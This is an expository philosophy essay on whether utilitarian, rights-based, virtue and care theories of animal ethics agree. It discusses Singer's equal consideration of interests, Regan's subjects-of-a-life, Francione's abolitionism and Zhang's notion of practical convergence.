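# Sentiocentrism, rights, virtue and care: do they agree on how to treat sentient animals?

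## Sentience, exploitation and what it means for moral theories to agree

Sentiocentrism, or sentientism, is the view that all sentient beings, and only they, count morally for their own sake. A being is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad to it. The view includes humans, dogs, pigs and hens, and excludes rocks, rivers and, as far as anyone knows, plants. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, gave it a classic statement in 1789, when he wrote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk.

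Philosophers who share this starting point build different moral theories on it. Some want the best overall result for all the creatures affected, while others think that animals have rights that no good result can override. Still others start from good character, or from the ties between particular people and particular animals. It is an open question whether these theories condemn and permit the same things on farms, in laboratories and in the wild, and the answer depends largely on what we mean by a few ordinary-looking words.

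### Who counts

Some writers, including Lee (2022) in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, use "sentience" for any conscious experience. Lee notes that others reserve the word for the capacity for pleasure and pain. The two uses would differ only for a creature that consciously saw and smelled things but felt no pleasure or pain. The narrower use suits arguments about farming and killing, which concern animals that feel both.

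A being has an interest in something when it can make that being's life go better or worse. On Lee's account, two interests are equal when they would change their holders' welfare by the same amount. To give a being moral consideration is to take its interests into account, for its own sake, when deciding what to do. MacClellan (2012), in *Minding Nature*, includes "for its own sake" in his definition. The phrase matters because a man who refrains from kicking a dog only because its owner would be upset is considering the owner rather than the dog.

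Lee defines speciesism as the view that a human's interests count for more than the equal interests of an animal of any other species. Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970, and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer made it famous by comparing the attitude with racism and sexism. In Lee's example, a human and an octopus suffer pains that lower their welfare equally. A speciesist thinks the human's pain matters more simply because a human has it, not because it hurts more or has worse effects. Someone who believes that human interests are nearly always larger than animal ones, but that equal interests matter equally, is not a speciesist in this sense. So one can reject speciesism and still think that a person loses more by dying than a hen does.

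The environmental thinker John Rodman introduced the word "sentientism" in 1977 to criticise Singer's philosophy. He called it "a kind of zoöcentric sentientism" and objected that it reduced the rest of nature to mere things. In 1980 the theologian Andrew Linzey defined sentientism as an attitude that arbitrarily favours sentient beings over non-sentient ones. Defenders later adopted the label. MacClellan prefers "sentiocentrism", which he applies to any moral theory that makes sentience necessary and sufficient for moral standing. This term matches the older "anthropocentrism" (only humans count) and "biocentrism" (all living things do).

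In 2016 the philosopher Shelly Kagan made a version of Rodman's complaint, arguing that if speciesism is a mere prejudice in favour of humans, then Singer's position could equally be called a prejudice in favour of the sentient. Lee replies that nearly everyone grants that some non-humans have interests, whereas no non-conscious thing clearly has any, so it is doubtful that sentientists are discounting anybody's interests. Lee concludes that sentientism is best understood as the claim that consciousness is what gives a being interests. As Lee acknowledges, this reply concerns the burden of proof. It will not persuade a biocentrist who is already convinced that a tree has a good of its own.

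Sentiocentrism comes in equal and graded forms. MacClellan draws on Kenneth Goodpaster, who in 1978 distinguished whether a being counts from how much it counts. In the equal form, equal interests weigh the same whoever has them. In the graded form, a being's weight rises with its degree of sentience, which supporters think increases with cognitive, emotional and social complexity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* describes related theories in which sentience is reason enough not to harm an animal directly, but rationality, autonomy and self-consciousness give human interests priority when they conflict with animal interests. A person could hold any of these positions and sincerely say that all sentient beings count.

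### From who counts to what we owe them

A theory of who counts morally does not by itself forbid much in particular. Spelman points out in *Theories of Moral Considerability* that someone who knew sentientism was true would still not know whether eating meat is wrong. They would also have to know whether animals have rights, or how to weigh animals' interests against those of others.

One also needs an account of what is good and bad for a sentient being, which critics often confuse with sentiocentrism itself. They assume that if sentience is what matters, suffering must be the only harm and anaesthetic would prevent every wrong. *Dispelling common misconceptions about sentience-centered ethics* (2025), a guide from the advocacy organisation Animal Ethics, replies that a sentient being can be harmed by the absence of something good as well as by the presence of something bad. A painless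 death harms by depriving the being of something good. The guide also considers a person who is assaulted while unconscious and never learns of it. The sentience criterion establishes that there is a victim, while a theory of well-being is needed to explain why the assault harms her. A sentiocentrist may accept a theory that includes thwarted preferences as well as bad experiences.

Four frameworks have given the most developed accounts of what we owe to animals. Utilitarian sentiocentrists believe that sentient beings are the ones who count morally, and that we should bring about the best total balance of good over bad for all of them. They rule out no kind of act in advance, because they judge each act by its consequences for everyone affected.

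Rights theorists hold that individuals have claims that protect them even when overriding those claims would do more good overall. The philosopher Tom Regan attributed such rights to every "subject-of-a-life", an individual with beliefs, desires, memory, a sense of the future and a welfare of its own. The legal scholar Gary Francione defends abolitionism, the view that all use of animals as property must end, however well their owners treat them.

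Virtue ethicists judge conduct by the character traits it expresses, such as compassion or cruelty. They ask how a person of good character would live among animals, and what a practice reveals about the people who take part in it.

Care ethicists ground duties in relationships, dependence and attention to particular individuals. For them, it matters whether this ewe belongs to this shepherd's flock, whether she depends on the shepherd for food and shelter, and how she is faring today.

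These frameworks differ in how far they accept sentiocentrism. Utilitarianism accepts that every sentient being counts and adds a rule that determines what follows. Other views accept sentiocentrism only in part. Regan's criterion requires more than sentience, and a care ethicist may think that a relationship creates duties which sentience alone does not. Other frameworks could also be included. Palmer and Sandøe's *Animal Ethics* surveys contractarianism and respect for nature alongside utilitarianism, rights and "contextual" views, and the first two rest on something other than sentience.

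The difference between full and partial acceptance matters when comparing theories, because a utilitarian and a rights theorist who disagree about crabs may be disagreeing about whether crabs count rather than about what we owe to animals that do. Zhang (2021), in *Convergence and Value in Environmental and Animal Ethics*, avoids this confusion by considering mainly mammals more than a year old, since all the main authors in the debate on animal experiments agree that these matter. This restriction is sensible, but it largely leaves out birds and fish, which make up most of the animals that people farm and catch.

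### Use, harm, killing and the word "needless"

An ordinary dairy farmer takes a cow's milk, separates her from her calf, and sends her to slaughter when her yield falls. Moral theories can treat these acts quite differently, so it helps to distinguish between killing, harmful use and harmless use. Killing ends an animal's life, with or without pain. Harmful use leaves the animal worse off than it would have been without the use, for instance through confinement or injury. Harmless use leaves it no worse off, and a plausible example is collecting eggs from well-kept hens that their owner will never slaughter.

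The concept of exploitation cuts across this division. In an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most general definition is that A exploits B when A takes unfair advantage of B. A later entry separates harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off, from mutually beneficial exploitation, in which both parties gain and most philosophers think the wrong lies in some unfairness. If animals can be exploited in this second way, a harmless use of them may still be wrong.

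Other writers define exploitation differently. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, holds that to exploit someone is to use them by taking advantage of a vulnerability, which is typically degrading but not wrong by definition. *Abolish exploitation*, an opinion piece in The Ecologist, equates exploitation with treating a living being as property, which makes every owned animal an exploited one. Zuolo (2017), in *Human-Animal Relations and the Idea of Cooperation*, ranks human dealings with animals from exploitation, where people neglect the animal's welfare, up to companionship. In cooperation, which falls between the two, people use animals to produce something valuable without harming them and in a way that suits their natural behaviour.

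An abolitionist and Zuolo could thus agree on all the facts about a contented working dog and still disagree about whether its handler exploits it. The least misleading definition of "exploitation" is using a being for one's own benefit in a way that wrongs it, which leaves open whether all use does so. This definition makes "exploitation is wrong" true but uninformative, because two people can both affirm it without agreeing on which uses wrong the animal.

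Much the same goes for "needless". Needless harm is harm not required for any sufficiently important end, so calling a harm needless involves two judgements. Whether the harm is required is largely a factual matter, such as whether people can be healthy without meat or whether a laboratory could test a drug on cultured cells. Whether the end is important enough is a moral matter, and the theories judge it by different standards. A utilitarian weighs the pleasure of a meal, or the lives a drug might save, against what the animals lose. A rights theorist may hold that using an animal as a mere resource is wrong even when the harm is indispensable to a very good end.

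This is why near-universal opposition to needless harm is weak evidence of a common position. According to *Animal Welfare and Rights*, an encyclopedia entry, no philosopher or theologian has denied that there are limits on what we may do to animals. Even René Descartes, known for the theory that animals are automata that feel neither pleasure nor pain, is said to have treated his dog humanely. If even Descartes could have accepted that needless harm is wrong, that principle will not settle much about modern farming.

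### What counts as agreement

In an overview of ethical theories, Animal Ethics maintains that the most widely accepted ones, despite their differences, support moral consideration for every sentient being. The description of its *Wild animal suffering video course* makes the weaker claim that the theories all imply "(or are at least compatible with)" full consideration. This qualification makes a large difference, as Zhang's work on convergence shows.

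Zhang asks us to imagine two deliberately silly principles: that it is wrong to kill innocent people on Mondays, and that it is permissible to kill them on Tuesdays. The principles are compatible because they never apply to the same act, but nobody would say their holders share a view about killing. Two principles agree only if they apply to at least some of the same cases and give the same verdict in those cases. Similarly, a rights theory that covers only adult mammals is compatible with a duty to spare crabs, but accepting the theory does not mean endorsing that duty.

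Practical convergence is agreement on which acts are required, allowed or forbidden, and Zhang treats it as a matter of degree. It is total when two theories agree on every act, mass when they agree on many or most acts, and trivial when the overlap is small and more or less accidental. Zhang places a "non-trivial" range, with admittedly vague borders, between trivial and mass convergence, where the overlap is greater than one would expect by chance.

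Some trivial agreement between moral theories is almost guaranteed. Theories sometimes agree by luck. A murder usually breaches a duty not to harm the innocent and also fails to maximise happiness, so duty-based and utilitarian theorists both condemn it. But if the victim's death would delight enough people, a simple utilitarian calculation could justify it. Philosophers also adjust their theories to fit convictions that nearly everyone holds, such as that it is wrong to torture children for fun.

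Zhang's scale measures how many acts two theories agree on, not how much the agreement matters. A shared verdict on industrial farming would affect far more animals than shared verdicts on circuses, pony rides and zoos combined. Zhang also sets virtue ethics aside because it is primarily about what makes a person good. Applying the scale to it requires turning judgements of character into verdicts on acts, for instance by asking what a virtuous person would characteristically do.

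Explanatory convergence is agreement on why acts are right or wrong, and it may be shallow or deep. A utilitarian and a rights theorist can both say that a farmer acts wrongly because the farmer makes a pig suffer. But they will disagree about why the suffering makes the act wrong. The utilitarian will point to the balance of good and bad in the outcome, and the rights theorist to a claim the pig has against such treatment. In Zhang's terms, they converge on a derivative explanation but not on the fundamental one. The difference matters if hurting one pig would spare ten others, because the utilitarian then has a reason to hurt it that the rights theorist may reject.

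For policy, agreement on what to do may be enough. Zhang observes that showing rival camps how far they already agree could make it easier to pass environmental laws. The same applies to animal laws, since legislators can support a ban on cages for different reasons. Philosophers from rival schools have already signed the Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation of 2022. But a coalition whose members have different reasons may not survive a change in circumstances. If a farm caused no suffering, for example, reformers who object to suffering could accept it, but abolitionists would still oppose it.

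Agreement would also matter as evidence. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Zhang quotes at length, thought that certain kinds of moral disagreement give us one of our strongest reasons to doubt that there are moral truths. Also, if people at least as likely to be right as we are reject our moral beliefs, we have grounds to be less sure of them. It would therefore be reassuring if theorists who start from welfare, rights, character and care reached the same conclusions, though how reassuring depends on how they reached them. If each group has adjusted its theory to fit the same prior conviction, their agreement is not much better evidence than the conviction was on its own. Conclusions that go against common opinion, such as the condemnation of most meat-eating, are less open to this suspicion, since hardly anyone would have adjusted a theory to reach them.

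Parfit thought the deepest disagreements were about the nature of morality and moral reasoning, more than about whether particular acts are wrong. The theorists could all condemn factory farming and still resolve almost none of these disagreements. To answer Parfit's worry, they would also have to agree on fundamental explanations.

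## Weighing the interests of every sentient being

Once utilitarians have decided who counts, their rule is simply that we should do whatever is best on balance for all of them. Most of the difficulty is in working out what this means in practice and whether it leaves anything out.

### From suffering to equal consideration

Bentham, in *A Utilitarian View*, an excerpt from his 1789 book on morals and legislation, complained that lawmakers had neglected the interests of animals and so degraded them into "the class of things". He compared their position with that of slaves, arguing that if black skin is no reason to abandon someone to a tormentor, neither is the number of legs they have. He also denied that reason or speech could mark the boundary, since a grown horse or dog is more rational and communicates better than a month-old baby.

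1000-Word Philosophy's *Can They Suffer?* (2022) challenges us either to give equal consideration to all who can suffer or to identify a difference between all humans and all other animals that makes it acceptable to inflict suffering on animals but not on humans. Intelligence, language and moral responsibility cannot be that difference, because some humans lack them. All humans belong to the same species, but anyone who appeals to this has to explain why species matters morally when race does not.

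Bentham's practical conclusions were milder than his argument might suggest. He saw nothing wrong with eating animals, because they do not live in dread of slaughter and a death at human hands can be quicker than a natural one. But he could find no reason to allow people to torment them.

Singer reached the same principle by starting from human equality. People differ in strength, intelligence and character, so "all humans are equal" is false as a description. In "All Animals Are Equal...," from *Animal Liberation Now* (2023), Singer takes it as a prescription for how we should treat people. A principle that covers everyone despite these differences cannot depend on anyone's abilities, and in *Equality for Animals?* he argues that only equal consideration of interests meets this condition. Once we accept this principle for humans, we have no good reason to limit it to our species. In *Utilitarianism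 and Vegetarianism*, Singer (1980) defines it as a requirement to take into account the interests of every being affected by an action and give them the same weight as the like interests of any other being.

Equal consideration does not require equal treatment. In Singer's example, concern for children's well-being requires us to teach them to read, while concern for pigs' well-being may require only that we leave them with other pigs in a suitable place. Pigs would not benefit from schooling, so we can give their interests equal consideration without providing it.

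Someone could accept all this without being a utilitarian, since a rights theorist can also give equal weight to like interests. Utilitarians need a further argument to show that we should add up the interests and maximise the total. The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought that the logic of moral language supplied one. When I make a moral judgement, I must be willing to apply it whichever position I occupy. Suppose I want to move someone's bicycle so that I can park my car. If I imagine having both our preferences, I will favour moving it, because the owner would mind only slightly and I badly need the space. Hare thought that the same reasoning, applied to everyone, yields utilitarianism. In *Personhood, Ethics, and Animal Cognition*, a review of a book by the philosopher Gary Varner, Berkey (2012) replies that people can universalise non-utilitarian principles too. I could consistently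 want everyone to respect property rights, even when I am the one who needs to park.

Singer now relies on a different argument. In the interview *Twenty Questions*, he follows the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick in treating a principle of universal benevolence as self-evident on reflection. Sidgwick was troubled that egoism seemed equally rational. Singer and his co-author Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek answer that evolution explains egoism's appeal in a way that undermines it, whereas it is hard to see how natural selection would have favoured concern for everyone. A rights theorist may doubt that benevolence is the only principle that avoids being undermined in this way.

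### The rule and a worked example

Let w_i(a) stand for the welfare of being i if we perform act a. The total welfare that results is then

W(a) = w_1(a) + w_2(a) + … + w_n(a),

where the sum includes every sentient being the act affects. An act is right if no other available act has a greater W. When we are unsure what will happen, we multiply each possible total by its probability and choose the act with the highest expected total. Species does not appear anywhere in the formula. A speciesist would have to add it, by multiplying the human terms by some number greater than one.

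Suppose that one chicken, raised in a crowded shed, provides dinner for four people. Each gets 10 units of pleasure from the chicken and would have got 8 from a lentil curry. The chicken's life contains 100 units more suffering than pleasure, and the farmer would not have bred it without the demand for these dinners. The totals are:

- Chicken: (4 × 10) − 100 = −60
- Lentils: 4 × 8 = 32

The numbers are invented to illustrate which quantities matter. The diners' stake in the decision is the 8 units they would lose by switching, not the 40 they get from eating chicken. Singer made this point in reply to Regan, who had objected to Singer's calling the pleasures of taste trivial. Singer admitted that the case for vegetarianism would be weaker if vegetarian food were uniformly awful, and he agreed with a critic who had guessed that the recipes in *Animal Liberation* were part of the argument.

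The example also shows that the lentils can be the better choice even if we don't weigh a chicken's suffering equally with a human's. The chicken dinner is better only if we count the bird's suffering at less than 8 per cent of its full weight. Someone who thought a chicken's pain mattered a tenth as much as a human's would still have to choose the lentils.

Real decisions affect more people, including farmers and slaughterhouse workers. Regan complained that Singer had not done the full calculation. Singer agreed but argued that the losses from closing factory farms would occur once, while the suffering would otherwise continue indefinitely. He also conceded to critics that one shopper among millions is unlikely to affect how many birds farmers raise. But he replied that there must be thresholds at which a fall in demand closes a farm or prevents one from opening. If one new vegetarian in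 10,000 triggers such a change and spares 100,000 birds, each of the 10,000 has spared ten in expectation. This argument works as long as shoppers cannot tell how close the next threshold is. Someone who knew that a purchase would make no difference would not have this reason to abstain.

### Pleasure, preferences and priorities

The formula does not define welfare. Hedonist utilitarians identify it with pleasure minus pain, while preference utilitarians identify it with getting what one wants. The two views usually agree about a hen with a broken leg, since she feels pain and wants it to stop. They can disagree when a being wants something other than experiences of its own. The American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give us any experiences we liked while we floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they want more from life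 than pleasant feelings.

Among animals, the difference matters most for those that can think about their own future. In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) explains that a preference utilitarian can distinguish beings who want to go on living from those whose desires concern only the present. Killing a being of the first kind thwarts a desire about the future, but killing one of the second kind instantly and painlessly does not.

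Singer was a preference utilitarian for most of his career. He already had doubts when he and de Lazari-Radek began *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), and her criticisms, together with her answer to Nozick's example, persuaded him to become a hedonist. Singer acknowledges that under hedonism the distinction between self-aware persons and other sentient beings has no direct significance. It can still matter indirectly, because those who know that others like them are being killed will fear for themselves. The change removed a protection that Singer had previously reserved for persons, rather than extending it to animals such as chickens.

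Other theorists also count every being's welfare but weight it differently. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In the formula, they replace each w_i with a function of it that rises more and more slowly, such as its square root. Raising someone from 4 to 5 then adds about 0.24 to the total, while raising someone from 100 to 101 adds only about 0.05. Animal Ethics argues that prioritarians have an extra reason to help animals, since most animals are much worse off than most people. But it is not obvious how to compare animals with people. A contented mouse may have less welfare over its whole life than a miserable human, and few people would conclude that the mouse should get priority. If prioritarians instead judge each animal by how well its kind can live, they need a reason for making species relevant again.

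Suffering-focused theories give reducing suffering priority over promoting happiness. In the chicken example, a strict negative utilitarian ignores the pleasure of both meals and any pleasure in the chicken's life, and compares at least 100 units of suffering with none. The verdict is the same as on the classical sum, but more secure, because the classical verdict would reverse if the chicken could feed more than fifty people and their small gains outweighed its suffering. Those who think no amount of happiness can compensate for extreme suffering would reject the meal however many people shared it.

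### Does sentience vary too much?

Valadez argues in *Problems with Sentientist Politics* that sentience is not the same sort of thing in a chimpanzee and a toad, although equal consideration seems to presuppose that it is. He criticizes the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane, who defends basic rights for all sentient animals on the ground that they have equal moral worth.

Valadez draws on research in animal cognition to ask why, if sentience is the basis of moral worth, more complex sentience does not bring greater worth. A bottlenose dolphin named Natua was rewarded for telling high sounds from low ones. He learned to press a button to skip the trial when the sounds were hard to tell apart, which suggests that he was aware of his own uncertainty. Chimpanzees keep track of alliances and grudges, while chuckwalla lizards interact little except when mating. Great apes can probably suffer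 lasting trauma of a kind that snakes and frogs cannot.

Cochrane answers that a being either has interests or does not, so all who have them are equal. Valadez argues that this does not follow, using an example from Zuolo. A person either has money or does not, but some people have more than others. Valadez adds that we cannot weigh interests without looking at the animals that have them. A gorilla must eat for hours every day, while a ball python can go for months without food. He argues that taking such facts into account will lead us to systematically favour some kinds of animal over others, so the principle will no longer be egalitarian.

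The point about money shows that equal worth does not follow simply from the fact that all sentient beings have interests, but utilitarians do not need that inference. They give equal weight to equal amounts of welfare, wherever they occur. A missed meal harms the gorilla more than the python, so it counts for more, but if the python suffered as much as the gorilla, its suffering would count for just as much. Giving the gorilla a higher moral status as well would count its greater capacities twice. Valadez bases his proposed levels of status on vulnerability and developmental needs, not on greater worth, so he is closer to this position than his criticisms suggest.

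He also objects that equal worth would make it unjust to spend far more on human medicine than on the illnesses of frogs and squirrels. A utilitarian would reply that money should go where it does the most good, which need not mean equal budgets. But a utilitarian still has to accept that animals would probably receive much more than they do now.

Valadez's evidence does make the comparisons harder. Nobody has a scale for comparing a toad's distress with a chimpanzee's, and greater mental complexity does not always make suffering worse. A patient who understands that an injection will soon be over may suffer less than a dog at the vet's that does not understand this.

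### Why a utilitarian might live by firm rules

People who tried to calculate total welfare before every decision would do it badly. Hare's two-level utilitarianism, which he set out most fully in 1981, addresses this problem by separating what makes an act right from how we should decide what to do. The right act is always the one with the best total outcome, but the best way to decide may be to follow simple rules without thinking about totals at all.

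Delon, in *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism*, describes two imaginary characters Hare used to explain two-level utilitarianism. The "archangel" has unlimited knowledge and no bias, and can always work out the best act. The "prole" reasons so poorly that it would do best to rely on rules alone. Most of us fall between the two. We should absorb good rules so thoroughly that we feel guilty at the thought of breaking them, and reserve "critical" thinking for choosing the rules and for cases in which they conflict or give no guidance.

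These rules will often look like rights. Philosophers commonly ask whether a surgeon may kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Berkey explains that Hare's theory implies the surgeon should do it if we stipulate that everything will go to plan. But no actual surgeon could be sure enough of the consequences, and a profession whose members considered such killings case by case would do great harm, so surgeons should have a firm rule against killing patients. The same reasoning applies to animals, perhaps with more force, since the people who judge whether the benefits justify the harm are usually the people who benefit, and the animals cannot object.

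John and Sebo (2020), in *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals*, accept classical utilitarianism as the standard of right action. But they recommend that most people, in most situations, pursue the best expected outcome only in ways that respect rights and are compatible with caring relationships and a virtuous character. They allow exceptions, such as killing one person when it is the only way to save a million, though they think such cases are rare and that many people may never face one. They also think a good method for making decisions would rule out eating animals in all but the most exceptional circumstances, even if some farmed animals have good lives.

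Their argument relies on psychology. They describe an experiment by Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian in which people ate either dried beef or nuts and then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much a cow deserved moral concern. The beef-eaters gave an average rating of 5.57 and the nut-eaters 6.08. In another experiment, people learned about tree kangaroos in Papua New Guinea. Those led to think of the animals as food thought them less able to suffer, whether or not humans had killed them. A 2015 study by Rothgerber found that "conscientious omnivores", who try to eat only humanely produced meat, broke their own rules more often than vegetarians did and felt less guilty about it.

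These findings support a firm rule, though not conclusively. A half-point difference on a questionnaire completed just after a snack is weak evidence of lasting attitudes. People who become vegetarians may also be more committed from the start, although Rothgerber's result held whether people had chosen their diet for health or for ethical reasons. The stronger evidence probably comes from other parts of life, where people find it hard to keep to a policy with many exceptions.

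Two-level utilitarianism is one of the main ways utilitarians and rights theorists can come to agree about what to do. A utilitarian who has absorbed the right rules will not stop to calculate before refusing to hurt an animal for a modest gain. But the agreement depends on facts about human psychology and institutions, and people interpret those facts differently. Varner, working from Hare's theory, defends some humane animal farming, which John and Sebo's rules would forbid. John and Sebo also warn that it is tempting to choose rules we already like and then find a utilitarian justification for them.

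It is also unclear whether anyone can keep the two levels apart. Delon revives Bernard Williams's objection to Hare that the attitudes we adopt in daily life will clash with what we believe when we reflect. Some separation must be possible, since a judge can apply a law and later argue for its reform. But it is harder for a farmer to respect each animal as an individual while believing, on reflection, that another could replace it without loss.

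This approach also doesn't lead to agreement about why acts are wrong. Hare thought that rights theorists mistake useful rules for fundamental truths. As Berkey points out, rights theorists can reply that utilitarians mistake one morally relevant thing, happiness, for the foundation of everything else.

### Are sentient beings only containers?

The best-known objection to utilitarianism in animal ethics comes from Regan, who also defends animals. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (1985) compares the utilitarian's view of an individual to a cup that holds sweet and bitter liquids, where only the liquids have value. He argues that utilitarians likewise value the feelings of satisfaction in you or a pig, but not you or the pig. Singer has used a similar image himself, for the version of utilitarianism that counts the happiness of beings we might create. He warns against taking the image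 too seriously, because pleasure, unlike a liquid, cannot exist outside the one who feels it.

Pleasure needs a subject, but this does not show that the subject matters. Chappell gives a fuller reply in *Value Receptacles*. He agrees that it would be perverse to relieve Bob's agony merely to reduce the amount of agony in the universe, as though Bob were only its location. But a utilitarian can hold that Bob's agony is bad because it is bad for him. On this view, we have reason to relieve it because doing so helps Bob, whether he is a human or a pig.

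A second form of the worry is that utilitarians treat individuals as interchangeable. Chappell imagines Connie, who has enough antidote to save only one of two poisoned people. Total welfare will be the same whichever one she saves, so she feels indifferent, as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell thinks Connie is making a serious moral mistake, but that utilitarians can avoid it by valuing each person's welfare separately and not merely as a contribution to the total. Someone who did this would feel torn between the two victims, because each gives her a distinct reason to act and she can respond fully to only one.

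The philosopher Seth Lazar objected that this changes only our attitudes, whereas the original complaint was about what we ought to do, namely that we should not assume a benefit to one person cancels an equal loss to another. Chappell (2018) agrees that we should not assume this, and regards the point as central to his own account. A gain to one individual may outweigh another's loss, but the loss is still a reason for regret. In *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell goes further and argues that fully respecting separate individuals requires adding up the harms to them. If each victim matters, then torturing five people to death is five times as bad as torturing one to death.

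This seems to me a good answer to the cup analogy, but it doesn't address another of Regan's examples. Aunt Bea is old, rich and sour, and wants to go on living. Her nephew could have her killed without being caught and give a large part of her money to a children's hospital. If the benefits to the children are great enough, the utilitarian standard requires him to do it. Hare would say that the nephew should never trust such a calculation, least of all when he stands to inherit, and in practice that is surely right. Regan objects that her murder would be wrong even if the calculation were correct. A utilitarian can care about Aunt Bea for her own sake and still conclude that she should be killed, so to rule out killing her Regan needs the further claim that she has a right not to be sacrificed.

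## Animals as holders of rights

Regan thinks Aunt Bea has a right to live, so her nephew may not kill her even to pay for a children's hospital. In his lecture slides *The Philosophy of Animal Rights*, Francione describes a right as a way of protecting an interest, but adds that rights are not absolute. For instance, you may kill someone who has a right to life if that is the only way to stop him from killing you.

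Regan, Francione, Alasdair Cochrane and the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard all hold that animals have rights. They disagree about what gives an animal rights and which of its interests those rights protect, and therefore about whether people may ever own or use animals.

### Regan and equal inherent value

Regan starts from what he takes us to believe already about people. If killing Aunt Bea would be wrong however much good it did, a moral theory should explain why. His explanation, which he extends from people to animals, goes like this:

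1. People have inherent value. They matter as individuals, however useful, happy or talented they are.
2. All who have inherent value have it equally. If some had more, slave-owners could defend slavery by claiming to be worth more than their slaves.
3. What people with inherent value have in common is that each is a subject-of-a-life, with a welfare that matters to them whether or not they are useful to anyone else.
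4. Many animals are also subjects-of-a-life, so they have inherent value too, and as much of it as we do.
5. We must treat those with inherent value with respect, and never as if they existed as resources for others. Regan calls this the respect principle.
6. Subjects-of-a-life can fare well or badly, so harming one of them merely to benefit others treats it as a resource. Each of them therefore has a right not to be harmed, which only special circumstances such as self-defence can override.

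Regan defends extending rights from people to animals by rejecting the grounds for excluding them. He rejects intelligence because some humans lack it, and membership of the human species because that would be speciesist. He also rejects the possession of an immortal soul, because it is more controversial than the moral question it is meant to settle. Finally, he argues that we cannot say animals have less inherent value than we do unless we are willing to say the same of humans with similar abilities.

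The utilitarian R. G. Frey objected that human lives are not equally valuable, since some people live in conditions we would not wish on our worst enemies. In the preface to the 2004 edition of his main book, Regan replies that Frey confuses how well a life is going with the value of the individual who lives it. A patient with dementia may have a much worse life than her doctor, but she has the same right not to be experimented on.

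Regan accepts inherent value because he thinks the best moral theory needs it, not because he claims to perceive it. He judges theories by their consistency, precision, scope, simplicity and fit with our considered moral beliefs, and he concedes that passing these tests does not prove a theory true. His case therefore depends on whether rival theories do worse. A two-level utilitarian can explain much of our horror at the nephew's plan without mentioning inherent value. Someone who thinks Aunt Bea has a right to live might base that right directly on her interest in living.

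It is also puzzling that inherent value should be all-or-nothing when memory, desire and a sense of the future come in degrees. The philosopher Evelyn Pluhar, commenting on Regan's preface, answers that what matters is whether an individual can care about what happens to it, however clever or sensitive it is. Her answer gives a reason for a threshold, much as citizens over the voting age have one vote each, regardless of how much they know about politics. But it also brings the criterion closer to sentience alone, since a creature that minds being in pain cares, in a basic way, about what happens to it.

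Regan concludes from animals' equal inherent value that we should completely abolish animal experiments, commercial animal farming, and commercial and sport hunting and trapping. A farmer who gives a veal calf straw, space and companions improves its life, but still treats it as something to eat. Regan thinks suffering makes this wrong worse but is not its source. He therefore criticizes people who condemn factory farms but accept traditional ones: "You don't change unjust institutions by tidying them up." He does accept that we should sacrifice a dog before a human in an overloaded lifeboat, because the human would lose more by dying.

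### Which animals are subjects-of-a-life?

Regan usually uses "animal" to mean a mentally normal mammal aged one year or more. He drew the line there to avoid endless dispute, since these animals fall inside the true boundary wherever it lies. He later argued that we have abundant reason to think birds are subjects-of-a-life and that fish may be. He treats being a subject-of-a-life as sufficient for inherent value, but leaves open whether something else might be sufficient too.

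The line doesn't clearly cover many farmed animals. Pigs usually go to slaughter at about six months old and veal calves before their first birthday, so both are younger than the mammals Regan was surest about. In The Philosopher's *Animals, Property and Personhood*, Francione estimates that people kill about 80 billion land animals and a trillion sea animals for food each year. Most of these are birds and fish, so whether they have rights on Regan's view depends on how we extend his criterion beyond the clear cases.

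The handbook chapter *Animal Rights* describes a framework that the philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues published in 2021 for judging whether invertebrates are sentient. They looked for evidence such as pain receptors connected to integrative brain regions, and behaviour that balances avoiding a threat against gaining a reward. They found enough evidence in octopuses, crabs and their relatives to recommend protecting these animals under British animal welfare law. But a crab might feel pain without having memories, desires and a sense of its own future, so Regan's criterion could still exclude it.

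If we are unsure whether an animal has rights, we could play safe and treat it as though it had them whenever there is a realistic chance that it does. Or we could discount its rights by the probability that it has them, so that a one-in-ten chance would give them a tenth of their full weight. Discounting does not work if rights have infinite weight, because a tenth of infinity is still infinity. It suits rights with thresholds, which we may override when enough is at stake.

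### Francione and the right not to be property

Francione thinks Regan requires too much of animals. In The Philosopher, he argues that any sentient being has an interest in continuing to live. He imagines Fred, who has late-stage dementia and enjoys every second of his life but never thinks beyond the next one. We would not take Fred's organs or use him in a lethal experiment, and Francione thinks this is mainly because it would wrong Fred, whatever his family felt. Sara also has dementia, but can remember one minute back and plan one minute ahead. If Sara has an interest in living and Fred does not, that interest must begin at some span of awareness between one second and one minute, and Francione thinks any cutoff would be arbitrary.

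The example does not quite prove his conclusion. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, yet some men are bald and others are not. An interest in living might also grow stronger gradually, with no clear starting point. But Fred's case shows that we protect people who lack the sense of the future that Regan mentions. Anyone who protects Fred but not an equally sentient hen needs to identify a relevant difference between them.

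Francione also argues that sentience exists to keep animals alive, so a sentient being must have an interest in staying alive. This argument is weaker, because a trait that evolved to aid survival need not make survival good for the animal. His better argument, in Abolitionist Approach's *Excerpt from Introduction to Animal Rights*, is that death deprives a sentient being of all the experiences it would otherwise have had.

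Francione (1997), in *Animal Rights Theory and Utilitarianism*, gets from this interest to a right by borrowing an idea from the philosopher Henry Shue, who wrote only about humans. Shue called a right basic if nobody can enjoy any other right without it. Physical security is an example, because freedom of speech is of little use to people whom others may kill at will. Francione argues that owners may kill their animals whenever they see a benefit in it, so animals cannot have meaningful rights while they remain property. He concludes that the one right they must have is the right not to be property. This does not commit him to giving animals the vote or protecting them from every harm.

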